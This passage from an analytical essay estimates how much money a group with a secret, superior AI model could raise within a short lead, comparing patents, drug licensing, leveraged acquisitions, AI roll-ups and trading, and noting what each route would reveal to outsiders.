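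A ruling in April 2026 made mistakes in naming inventors riskier. Fortress Iron, which sells railings, had left a Chinese co-inventor off two patents and later couldn't find that person to correct the error. The Federal Circuit held both patents invalid. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) calls it a case of first impression.

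Everyone in that dispute was human, but lawyers quickly saw its relevance to AI. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* argues that treating AI as a tool is now the only coherent approach, because if an AI could be a true co-inventor, applicants would have to leave it off the patent and could never correct the omission. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises companies accused of infringing a patent to consider disputing who invented it and to seek evidence of how the owner used AI.

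### What the group would have to swear

Each person the group names as an inventor must sign a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. The standard forms have no question about what an AI contributed, and the USPTO generally presumes that the named people are the actual inventors. But applicants must disclose anything they know to be material to whether the invention is patentable, which could include the fact that no human conceived it.

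A knowingly false declaration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If a court finds that the applicant deliberately deceived the office about something that mattered to its decision, the court can make the whole patent unenforceable. The office set up a fraud unit in 2025, but Squires describes its work as dealing with false claims to fee discounts, forged signatures, unregistered representatives and bulk filings by people who never pay.

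A false claim of inventorship would therefore probably survive examination and come out later, when the group sued someone or tried to sell the patent. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting what people contributed. Such records would help an honest group defend its patents, but they would also show how much the model had done. The model's logs could be evidence too. *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026) cites a court's order that OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations as a sign that AI use may leave records an opponent can demand.

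### What drug companies have paid

Drug discovery offers the clearest evidence of what buyers will pay for inventions made with AI, because the companies often announce the price. Insilico Medicine uses AI to find disease targets and design molecules. Isomorphic Labs is an Alphabet company that grew out of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The companies' own announcements give these terms:

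| Deal | What the buyer got | Cash upfront | Further payments, before royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico and Exelixis, September 2023 | A cancer drug cleared for its first human trial | $80 million | Not announced |
| Isomorphic and Eli Lilly, January 2024 | Research on molecules not yet designed | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Isomorphic and Novartis, January 2024 | Research on molecules not yet designed | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion |
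| Insilico and Menarini, January 2024 | A cancer drug not yet tested in people | $12 million | Roughly $490 million |

In the three deals with announced totals, the upfront cash was 2 to 3% of the maximum. The rest depends on events such as successful trials, approval and high sales. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of approval, which took an average of 10.5 years. If all $490 million of Menarini's further payments depended on approval, they would be worth about $39 million on average at those odds, before discounting for the delay. Some payments come earlier and are more likely, but the announced total is a poor guide to what Insilico will receive.

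A drug that has worked in patients is worth far more than a promising design. In December 2022, Takeda agreed to pay Nimbus Therapeutics $4 billion upfront for a psoriasis drug that had succeeded in a mid-stage trial. Nimbus had designed the drug with the help of Schrödinger's physics-based software. Reaching that stage took years, and a secret model could not speed up patients' response to treatment.

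Developing a drug candidate takes months, even before it is tested in people. Insilico reported that its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of about 13 months each, and the fastest took nine. A much better model might need fewer attempts, but laboratories would still have to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals. The group would also need people who know how to manage this work. An AI lab can buy that expertise, as Anthropic did with its purchase of Coefficient Bio.

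Isomorphic got its money without having a molecule to sell, but it relied on AlphaFold's public success and was more than two years old when it signed its first two deals. An unknown group with a secret model would have to prove itself by letting a drug company test its molecules. Getting $12 million to $80 million for one good candidate would be an excellent result in its first year.

### A few patents are worth most of the money

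Filing hundreds of patent applications wouldn't reliably bring in hundreds of times as much as filing one. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) studied eight sets of inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the most valuable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Alfonso Gambardella, Dietmar Harhoff and Bart Verspagen (2008) surveyed European inventors and estimated that the average patent was worth more than €3 million and the median patent about a tenth of that. They estimated the most common value at a few thousand euros.

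On the second study's figures, 100 patents might be worth €300 million in total, but most of the money would come from a few of them. The group may not know which ones until companies try to use them, and if it sells early, it could easily sell the best one for an ordinary price. A model that is good at predicting commercial value as well as inventing could avoid some of these losses. But the patents studied all came from human inventors, and many good AI inventions arriving at once could also make the typical one worth less.

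### Patents compared with trade secrets

A group can keep an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it. Secrecy costs little and needs no human inventor, so it avoids the legal problem in the DABUS cases. It suits a manufacturing process that nobody can work out from the finished product, but it is useless for most drugs because a chemist can analyse a pill. It may be the only choice for a mathematical discovery, since nobody can patent a theorem.

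The biggest drawback of a trade secret is that it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently. Once rivals have an equivalent model, they may find the same process within weeks, but a patent would still stop them from using it. Patents can therefore turn a six-month lead into a two-decade advantage, which the group's trading profits and software contracts would not do.

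Delaying the choice is risky. American law generally bars a patent once the owner has been selling the invention for more than a year, even under a secret contract, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019). If a rival patents the process first, a company that was already using it in secret can normally continue only if it began at least a year before the rival filed, so a group six months into its lead would not qualify.

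### What the filings would reveal

A published patent discloses how to make the invention, but it doesn't have to disclose how the inventor thought of it. One strong patent would therefore reveal little about the group's model. Several hundred in batteries, antibodies and chip manufacturing would be much harder to explain. The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in the 2025 fiscal year, so 500 more would barely change the total, but anyone searching by applicant or inventor would find them together.

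The rules on human inventors make such a burst look stranger. If five people shared the credit for 500 inventions in six months, each would have conceived about four a week, whereas Thomas Edison received 1,093 American patents in his lifetime. A court would probably ask how an inventor had formed a complete idea of so many inventions in unrelated fields.

Patent applications are published about 18 months after filing, so the public would see the first ones a year after a six-month lead had ended. The group's patent lawyers would know sooner, because they would see every application before filing. The USPTO can also show applications with possible military uses to defence agencies, which can have the office block their publication. A drug company that licensed three excellent molecules for unrelated diseases from a tiny, unknown firm would wonder how the firm had found them. It would also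 have a legal reason to ask, since its rights would depend on a human having invented them.

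## Buying existing companies

A group that already has money can buy a company and have its AI do part of the company's work. When the sale closes, the buyer gets customers, staff, licences, records and signed contracts that a new company would need years to acquire. For example, the buyer of a bank's established contractor gets the bank as a client without first having to earn its trust. But a purchase takes months, and the seller, the lenders and sometimes the public learn who the buyer is.

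### A $200 million purchase

Suppose a services firm earns $25 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and a buyer pays eight times that, or $200 million, using $100 million of its own money (equity) and borrowing the rest. If AI doubles the earnings and the firm is still worth eight times earnings, its value rises to $400 million. After repaying the debt, the buyer has $300 million, three times what it put in. Without borrowing, it would have doubled its money.

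Debt magnifies losses in the same way. If earnings fall by a third, the firm is worth $133 million and the buyer's share only $33 million.

| Yearly earnings | Multiple | Value of the firm | Buyer's share after debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million (at purchase) | 8 | $200 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | 8 | $400 million | $300 million |
| $50 million | 5 | $250 million | $150 million |
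| $16.7 million | 8 | $133 million | $33 million |
| $16.7 million | 6 | $100 million | Nothing |

These figures leave out interest, which at 10% would cost $10 million a year, and restructuring costs such as severance pay. If earnings fall, the buyer could also lose the firm before it runs out of cash. The fall raises the debt from four times earnings to six, and loan contracts often set a limit between the two. If the firm exceeds that limit, the lender can demand repayment.

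Services firms have thin margins, so a small cut in costs can double earnings. If this firm spends $225 million to bring in $250 million, it has to cut its costs by only 11%. Thin margins also make losing clients dangerous. If a botched switch to AI drove away clients worth 3.3% of sales and costs stayed the same, earnings would fall by a third.

The multiple that the next buyer would pay is harder to predict. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that funds such purchases, hopes that AI will give services firms the margins of software companies, which would justify a higher multiple. A sceptical reply in Fortune (2025) argued that clients pay these firms for flexibility and for someone to blame, and that a services firm that uses AI will still sell at a services multiple. A secret capability adds another risk. When other investors learn that AI can do the firm's work, they may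 expect prices across the industry to fall, as IBM's shareholders evidently did with COBOL. If the multiple halved while earnings doubled, the firm would be worth only what the buyer paid for it.

Little of the gain would arrive as cash within a six-month lead. Half a year of the original earnings is $12.5 million, and interest takes $5 million of that. To turn the rest of the gain into cash, the buyer has to sell the firm or borrow more against it. A lender willing to lend four times earnings would lend another $100 million once earnings reached $50 million, which would return the buyer's whole stake. But the lender would probably want to see several quarters of the higher earnings first.

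### How long a purchase takes

Before signing, the buyer checks the firm's accounts, contracts and legal disputes, a process called due diligence. The table lists the main steps in buying an American company, some of which can overlap.

| Step | Usual or legal time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | One to three months | Nearly every purchase |
| Disclosing a stake above 5% | Five business days after crossing it | Public companies |
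| Merger notification | 30-day wait, or 15 for a cash tender offer | Most deals above $535.5 million and some above $133.9 million |
| Tender offer | At least 20 business days, or 10 for many friendly cash offers | Offers made directly to a public company's shareholders |
| Foreign-investment review | 45 days, up to 45 more, then 15 for the president to decide | Foreign buyers, and some buyers with foreign backers |

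The merger thresholds come from *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*, a yearly notice from the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers with the Justice Department. For deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the parties broadly have to notify only if one of them has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. A large AI lab that bought the $200 million firm would probably have to file and pay a $110,000 fee, but a small group might not.

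The 30-day wait for most notified deals (Dorsey, 2026) becomes much longer if the agencies send a "second request" for documents. In a recent case, Cintas and UniFirst, which both rent out uniforms, told the FTC that they had complied with their second requests, and two months later the agency sued to stop their $5.5 billion merger (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). Few of the roughly 2,500 deals notified each year end in court, and a group that owned no competing business would be unlikely to have this problem.

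The 10-day tender offer has existed only since April 2026. According to *SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026), the target company must have agreed to the merger, the buyer must offer a fixed cash price for all the shares, and no rival bid may appear. The waiting period for merger review can still keep the offer open for longer than 10 days.

A private firm can change hands within a month or two of signing, while a public company usually takes three to six months. Two deals from 2026 took nearly five months each. In one, American Express agreed to buy the restaurant-booking site TheFork for $700 million, as Mergers & Acquisitions' *American Express Purchases TheFork from Tripadvisor for $700M* (2026) reported on 15 June. It completed the purchase on 2 November, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *American Express finalise le rachat de TheFork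 auprès de Tripadvisor* (2026).

The other deal was Long Lake's $6.3 billion purchase of Amex GBT, a business travel agency. Long Lake was founded in 2023 to buy services firms and add AI to them. TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* lists an announcement on 4 May, a shareholder vote on 3 August and completion by 1 October. A group that started looking for a company on the first day of a six-month lead could therefore own a private one after two to five months, but it would probably not own a public one until rivals had caught up.

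### AI roll-ups

Long Lake is the largest example of an AI roll-up, a company that buys many firms in the same trade and runs them with shared AI. General Catalyst, one of its backers, has set aside $1.5 billion for roll-ups, according to Sourcery's interview with the head of the programme, *Inside General Catalyst's $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*. Long Lake's main rival is Thrive Holdings, which the venture firm Thrive Capital set up in 2025. By August 2026, Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 accounting and IT firms and had raised over $3 billion in total, according to *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

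Almost all the evidence that AI has made these firms more profitable comes from their investors. The table draws on General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025), Dina's article and PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026).

| Firms | Claimed result | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Dwelly, British rental agencies | Profit margins doubled where its software is fully in use | General Catalyst, an investor |
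| Dwelly | Over 300 homes per manager, up from about 100 | Dwelly |
| Crescendo, call centres | Gross margins heading for 60–65% or more | General Catalyst, an investor |
| Long Lake, managers of homeowners' associations | Staff 25–30% more productive | General Catalyst, an investor |
| Accounting firms backed by Thrive | Tax returns prepared in about a third less time | OpenAI and Thrive, both owners |
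| Shield, IT support | Help-desk requests resolved 36 times as fast | Thrive, the owner |

Only the first row shows a completed change in profit margins. It covers only the agencies where Dwelly had finished installing its software, which may be the ones where it worked best, and Dwelly had bought six agencies at that point. Ordinary roll-ups have also raised margins for decades without any AI, by merging the back offices of several small firms. Dina points out that nobody has audited Thrive's figures and that Thrive has published no baselines for them.

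The tax result is the easiest to relate to the $200 million example. If preparing returns makes up a third of a firm's costs and AI removes a third of that work, total costs fall by a ninth, or 11%, which is just enough to double the earnings. However, the firm would have to use the saved hours to cut its wage bill or take on more clients, and accountants may instead work less overtime during tax season.

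The tax software also took a long time to build. OpenAI wrote that its engineers had spent six months working on it with Thrive's engineers and the accounting firms. A group with a six-month lead would have used all of that lead on one task in one industry, though a much better model might need less help from engineers.

These companies' spending also suggests how much money the route can absorb. Crete, one of Thrive's accounting groups, planned to spend over $500 million on acquisitions in two years, or about $125 million every six months, according to The Star's *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (2025). Dina's *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (2026) reports that Beacon, another roll-up, buys roughly one small software firm a week and raised $225 million in June 2026. At that pace, a buyer would have to close about 26 deals within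 a six-month lead.

Buying one big company is quicker per dollar, but its shareholders want a large part of the gain. Long Lake paid $9.50 a share for Amex GBT, 60.2% above the last price before the announcement (Financier Worldwide, *Long Lake agrees $6.3bn take-private acquisition of Amex GBT*, 2026). If the buyer in the example paid 60% more, it would need $220 million of equity on top of its $100 million loan. Doubling the earnings would turn that equity into $300 million, a gain of 36% instead of 200%.

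### What AI labs have bought

AI labs have so far mostly used acquisitions and joint ventures to sell their models or to hire specialists. In December 2025, OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place engineers and researchers in the firms Thrive buys (OpenAI, 2025). Thrive Capital was already one of OpenAI's biggest investors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Each side therefore profits if the other looks successful, which is a reason to treat their joint results with caution.

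Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman set up Ode in July 2026. Ode helps businesses use AI, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode, AI Services Company* (2026). Hornstein's *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* reported Ode's first acquisition. Investment firms like Blackstone own many companies that could become Ode's customers, so Anthropic can reach those companies without buying them.

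In April 2026, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a secretive start-up with fewer than ten staff, many of them from Genentech's computational biology unit. *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) gives the reported price as just over $400 million in shares, or more than $40 million per employee. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* reported the deal without confirmation from either company. The price was about 0.1% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. An unknown group could not easily pay in shares and would have to use cash, because a seller would accept its shares only after seeing why they were valuable.

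### What others learn from a purchase

Lenders and sellers want to know that the buyer's money is real and legal. Banks have to check who owns the buyer and where its equity came from. If the group made its $100 million by trading, it would have to produce account statements, which would show the bank how fast it made the money. The bank may not need to know about the AI, since it can base the loan on the existing earnings of the company being bought. It would ask questions if the group tried to borrow against a forecast that those earnings would double.

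Buying a public company exposes much more. An investor who acquires more than 5% of the shares and wants influence over the company has to publish its identity, the source of its funds and its plans. Later documents add details that outsiders can piece together. In *How Ken Chenault Became Travel's Most Consequential Non-Operator*, Ali (2026) describes spending a day with colleagues going through the filings for the Amex GBT deal. They worked out how much several shareholders had made and noticed one person's name recurring in unexpected places.

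Merger notifications are confidential, but they give officials the buyer's analysis of the deal, which might mention what its AI can do. A court has struck down a longer form that asked for more explanation, and the older form has applied since 19 March 2026 while the FTC appeals, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for allegedly violating the filing rules.

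The firm's staff would learn the most about the AI. Thrive's accounting arm has over 2,000 professionals, and anyone who reviews tax returns can see which ones the software gets right. Employees of a firm with a secret model would soon notice if the model handled cases that the public models they use at home cannot.

### What the buyer can use at once

The buyer gets the company's earnings, staff and equipment from the first day. Most customers usually stay too. Business Travel News reported that Amex GBT told investors it had kept 96% of its clients since buying a rival, CWT, the previous September. But some contracts let a client leave when the owner changes, and others forbid using the client's records to train a model. Licensing rules can also limit who may own a company. American states generally require accountants to own most of any firm that audits companies, so outside investors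 tend to buy only its tax and consulting business.

New management can arrive almost as quickly. Amex GBT announced a new chief executive within days of the sale, and the old one moved to Long Lake, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026). Changing how thousands of people work takes much longer, especially when 50 small firms keep their records in different ways. A factory or laboratory may need years of building and testing before a better model makes much difference to its output. Reselling a firm at a good price also takes time, because buyers normally want to see a year or two of improved accounts.

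Long contracts can make this slowness less costly if the price is fixed rather than billed by the hour. If a client has agreed to pay $10 million a year for three years, the firm keeps whatever AI saves until the contract ends, even if rivals get an equivalent model after six months. At renewal, the client will ask for a lower price.

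## How much capital could be raised before rivals catch up

How much a group can raise depends first on how long it has the capability to itself. Nobody has measured a secret lead directly, because the public learns about unreleased models late or never. Researchers have instead measured how long other developers take to match models already on sale, and their results suggest about 3 to 12 months.

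### How long an AI lead lasts

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model, 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other leading open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

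The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index of model ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten when they were private. The private figure is probably the better guide here, because client work and trading involve problems that no developer has trained on.

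Rival labs are closer to the leaders than open models are. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's general index, while the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169. Epoch's four-month average gap for open models corresponds to eight points, so Google's three-point gap is about six weeks. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174, according to *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026).

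These comparisons all start at public release, but a secret lead starts with the first internal use. If a lab uses a model for two months before releasing it, and open models take another four to match it, six months pass before everyone has an equivalent. A rival lab might have one within weeks. The six months matter more for contract work, because the premium disappears when clients can cheaply do the work themselves. Trading profits shrink if even one rival has an equivalent model and trades with it.

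### Why a secret lead may be longer or shorter

A lab can stay ahead for longer if its AI speeds up its research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

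Anthropic's recent speed-up may be the same one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. If Anthropic's speed-up was also a one-off, its recent pace doesn't imply that it will keep pulling away.

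A faster pace also helps only a group that keeps improving its model. Suppose a lab is four months ahead and progresses twice as fast as its rivals. After six months it has made a year's worth of progress at their pace, so it is ten months ahead. A small group that can't train a successor loses its four-month lead after four months, however quickly it built its model. Meanwhile, its rivals' computing capacity keeps growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

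Safety concerns could keep a model secret for longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that staff at both labs doubt whether their strongest models should ever be released. New laws could shorten the period of secrecy. Amodei has proposed making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require the lab to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way.

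The biggest uncertainty is whether the group is the only one with the capability. Big Technology suggests there may be five to seven top labs. Suppose a group has six rivals, each with a 20% chance of already having an equivalent model in secret. If those chances are independent, the probability that no rival has one is 26%. Labs use similar methods and so tend to succeed or fail together, which makes that probability somewhat higher, but no group could be confident of a monopoly.

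Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a short lead, and six months for a medium one. A lab that keeps improving its model could hold a twelve-month lead, but few small groups could expect to.

### Trading profits with and without a limit

At the Kelly leverage, a trading account typically grows by a factor of exp(S²·T/2), where S is the Sharpe ratio and T is the time in years. The middle column of the table applies this formula to accounts of $10 million and $1 billion. In the last column, the account compounds until it makes $3 million a day, the most that the square-root law allowed for a 0.2% edge in American shares, and then earns that amount each day after that.

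| Starting money, Sharpe ratio | Balance after 3, 6 and 12 months, no limit | Same, with at most $3 million profit a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, 2 | $16 million, $27 million, $74 million | The same |
| $10 million, 3 | $31 million, $95 million, $900 million | $31 million, $95 million, $444 million |
| $10 million, 4 | $74 million, $546 million, $30 billion | $74 million, $257 million, $627 million |
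| $1 billion, 2 | $1.6 billion, $2.7 billion, $7.4 billion | $1.2 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.7 billion |
| $1 billion, 3 | $3.1 billion, $9.5 billion, $90 billion | $1.2 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.7 billion |
| $1 billion, 4 | $7.4 billion, $55 billion, $3 trillion | $1.2 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.7 billion |

At a Sharpe ratio of 2, the limit of $3 million a day doesn't affect the small account within the year, but at 4 it cuts the balance after six months from $546 million to $257 million. The large account reaches the limit immediately, so its Sharpe ratio makes no difference. A trader with many edges could do better. If the limit were $26 million a day, roughly what Medallion made, $1 billion at a Sharpe ratio of 3 would grow to about $2.5 billion after three months, $4.2 billion after six and $7.5 billion after twelve.

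The figures for the small account are optimistic because they assume Kelly leverage, which is 20 times at a Sharpe ratio of 2 and an unlevered volatility of 10%. Few brokers would lend a newcomer that much. At four times leverage, the account would typically have about $14 million after six months instead of $27 million.

### An estimate for each route

The figures in the next table are illustrations based on stated assumptions, not forecasts. They show the money received after the direct cost of running the model, but before salaries and tax.

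In the middle case for trading, the small trader has a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the large trader makes $3 million a day. In the low case, the true edge is half what the trader believes, so the small trader's account doesn't grow. The large trader notices its high trading costs, cuts its orders and earns an eighth of what it makes in the middle case. In the high case, the small trader has a Sharpe ratio of 4 with the $3 million limit, and the large trader matches Medallion's daily profit.

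For software, the low case follows the median company in Stripe's top 100 AI companies, which took almost a year to reach $1 million in annualised revenue. The middle case follows Base44's profits, and the high case follows Lovable's sales, with 30% spent on computing. All three assume that sales or profits rose in a straight line between the known dates. Even rapid growth adds little in six months to a business that starts from almost nothing. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and at that rate sales only triple in six months.

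The middle case for contract work assumes that the model's workload rises steadily to that of 1,000 freelancers after six months and keeps rising at the same pace. In the high case, it rises five times as fast. Each hour of work brings in $22, clients accept 80% of the projects, and computing costs 29% of sales. In the low case, clients reject so many projects that the group gives up.

The low case for investment is zero, because unknown founders may raise nothing. The middle case is Periodic Labs' $300 million after about six months. The high case uses the largest amount raised by each date: SSI's $1 billion after three months, Thinking Machines' $2 billion after four, and SSI's total of $3 billion after ten.

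Licensing brings in nothing for nine months, the time Insilico's fastest drug candidate took, and then either $12 million or $80 million for one drug. After three months, a buyer with $100 million completes the $200 million acquisition described earlier. In the middle case, earnings double six months later. In the high case, earnings also double, and the buyer borrows another $100 million by the end of the year. In the low case, earnings fall by a third and the buyer loses its stake.

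Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases in millions of dollars.

| Route | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Who would learn what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with $10 million | 0 / 6 / 64 | 0 / 17 / 247 | 0 / 64 / 617 | The broker sees the profits but not their cause |
| Trading with $1 billion | 23 / 185 / 1,650 | 46 / 370 / 3,300 | 93 / 740 / 6,600 | As above, and market makers notice their losses |
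| Software | 0 / 0.2 / 3 | 0 / 0.7 / 13 | 0.4 / 3 / 64 | Customers and rivals can use the product |
| Contract work | 0 / 2 / 10 | 0 / 8 / 39 | 0 / 31 / 156 | Clients see the quality of the work, and marketplaces see its volume |
| Investment | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 300 / 2,000 | 0 / 300 / 3,000 | Investors learn the plan and may want a demonstration |
| Licensing | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 80 | The buyer tests the invention, and the public can read the patent application after 18 months |
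| Acquisition with $100 million | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 / 4 | −95 / 18 / 118 | The lender learns where the money came from, and staff see the AI at work |

A small group starting with $10 million and no investors would make about $26 million in six months from trading, software and contract work in the middle case, and about $300 million in the high case. Both totals are too high, because the three businesses would compete for the same people and computers, and the group would have to put all its money into trading.

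### Which assumptions matter most

For a trader, the quality of the forecasts matters more than the length of the lead. Growth is proportional to the square of the Sharpe ratio but only to the first power of time, so doubling the ratio adds as much growth as quadrupling the lead. The edge matters even more once market capacity limits the profit. Raising the edge from 0.1% to 0.4% multiplies the large trader's six-month profit by 64, from $46 million to about $3 billion, while lengthening the lead from three months to twelve only quadruples the profit.

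A small group's total depends more on whether investors will back it than on any other assumption. In the high case, investors provide $2 billion in six months, nearly seven times as much as the group's other routes combined.

### Combining the routes

A six-month lead is barely long enough to raise investment and then buy companies with it. Suppose a group raises $1 billion in the third month and spends it on ten $200 million firms, borrowing half the price of each. If the purchases take three months, the group would own the firms just as the six-month lead ends. With a twelve-month lead, it could collect about $75 million after interest and begin to improve the firms' earnings. It would end the year with valuable businesses but little cash, and rivals could then make the same improvements in competing firms.

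Trading with the investors' money would pay sooner. If the company's directors agreed, $1 billion raised in the third month could earn $185 million by the sixth month at $3 million a day. But the founders would need to have told investors about the trading plan, so this approach would not suit a company that has promised to spend its money on research.

The group could instead trade first and show investors the brokerage statements, which would be evidence of skill without revealing how the model works. However, six months of trading at a Sharpe ratio of 2 gives a t-statistic of only 1.4, which about one unskilled trader in 13 would reach by luck. At a ratio of 4, the t-statistic would be 2.8, which only about one in 400 would reach. An investor would still wonder how many other traders had failed and stayed quiet.

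Doing contract work first and then trading with the income suits a group with no money, but the income arrives too late to compound much. At a Sharpe ratio of 2, a dollar that the group has on the first day typically grows to $2.70 by the end of six months, while a dollar that arrives after three months grows to $1.60 by then.

### Computing, taxes and lost research

A few dozen busy AI agents could use up the small group's entire $10 million stake. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a 36-hour research run inside a lab that used 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at list prices. At that rate, running one agent continuously for six months would cost about $150,000, so the stake would pay for 66 agents and leave nothing to trade with. A group that owned its model would pay less than the list price, but it would also have had to pay for training.

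Taxes would take a large part of what remained. An American company pays 21% federal tax on its profits, and an individual can pay up to 37% on short-term trading gains, before any state tax. At the top individual rate, the small trader's $17 million becomes less than $11 million. American taxpayers usually have to pay in quarterly instalments, so they would also have less to reinvest during the year.

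For a lab, the biggest drawback of using its computers to raise capital may be losing the research they could have done instead. OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, wrote that before its release, GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that staff became so much more productive that the company brought some plans forward by six months.

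A simple model in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough idea of the loss. It treats researchers' labour and computing for experiments as equally important, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to:

√(labour × computing)

Cotra estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic two to three times as fast, which implies that researchers get perhaps ten times as much done. If AI agents do nearly all the research labour and the lab gives half its computers to paid work, the labour and computing available for research both halve, so progress halves too. The speed-up falls to between 1 and 1.5 times, and the lab gives up most of what was lengthening its lead.

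This is a strong reason for a leading lab to avoid contract work, which needs a lot of computing. It is a much weaker reason to avoid trading on earnings reports, which might need only a tiny fraction of the lab's machines. A small group that couldn't train a better model anyway would lose less research.

### Compared with a frontier lab's spending

Even very successful trading would not pay for a frontier lab. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.6 billion that quarter, or around $190 million a day and $70 billion a year. The small group's $26 million would cover about three hours of those costs. The large trader's $370 million would cover two days, and Medallion's best years would each have covered about five weeks.

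The labs' future commitments are larger still. Parekh puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion, compared with Anthropic's $895 billion. Only investors and customers have supplied money on a similar scale, and both wanted evidence that the models worked. A group trying to finance each new frontier model's training in secret would almost certainly run out of money, but one that already had its model and needed only salaries and some rented computers could manage on much less.

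### Why the estimate could be far too low

Every figure in the estimate comes from markets and companies that a much more capable AI could change. Cotra argues that if the acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lab on that path might find hundreds of forecasting edges across bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares, rather than just one in one country's shares, and might write the software to trade on them within days.

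If the model found 100 unrelated trading edges, each able to earn $3 million a day, it would make about $75 billion a year. That is a fifth of the roughly $375 billion that trading firms and banks' trading desks took in during 2025, and enough to cover Anthropic's current costs. The model could also do contract work to a professional's standard in nearly every field. Winning 1% of the world's spending on IT services would bring in another $17 billion a year. The lead might also last well beyond twelve months, because each improvement would help produce the next.

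Some limits would remain, since drug trials take years, counterparties stop trading with someone who always wins, and regulators would notice anyone making $75 billion in a year. The argument also assumes that progress will keep speeding up, which nostalgebraist's explanation gives some reason to doubt. If that assumption is right, the high case could be too low by a factor of ten or more.

### Why it could be far too high

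A few ordinary setbacks would remove most of the profit in the middle case. Without them, the large trader makes $370 million over six months. If one rival has the same edge, each would make a quarter of that under the former trader's rule, or about $93 million. If market makers widen their prices as much as in the earlier example, the profit halves to $46 million. If the group spends the first three months opening accounts and building software, it halves again to $23 million, a sixteenth of the original figure.

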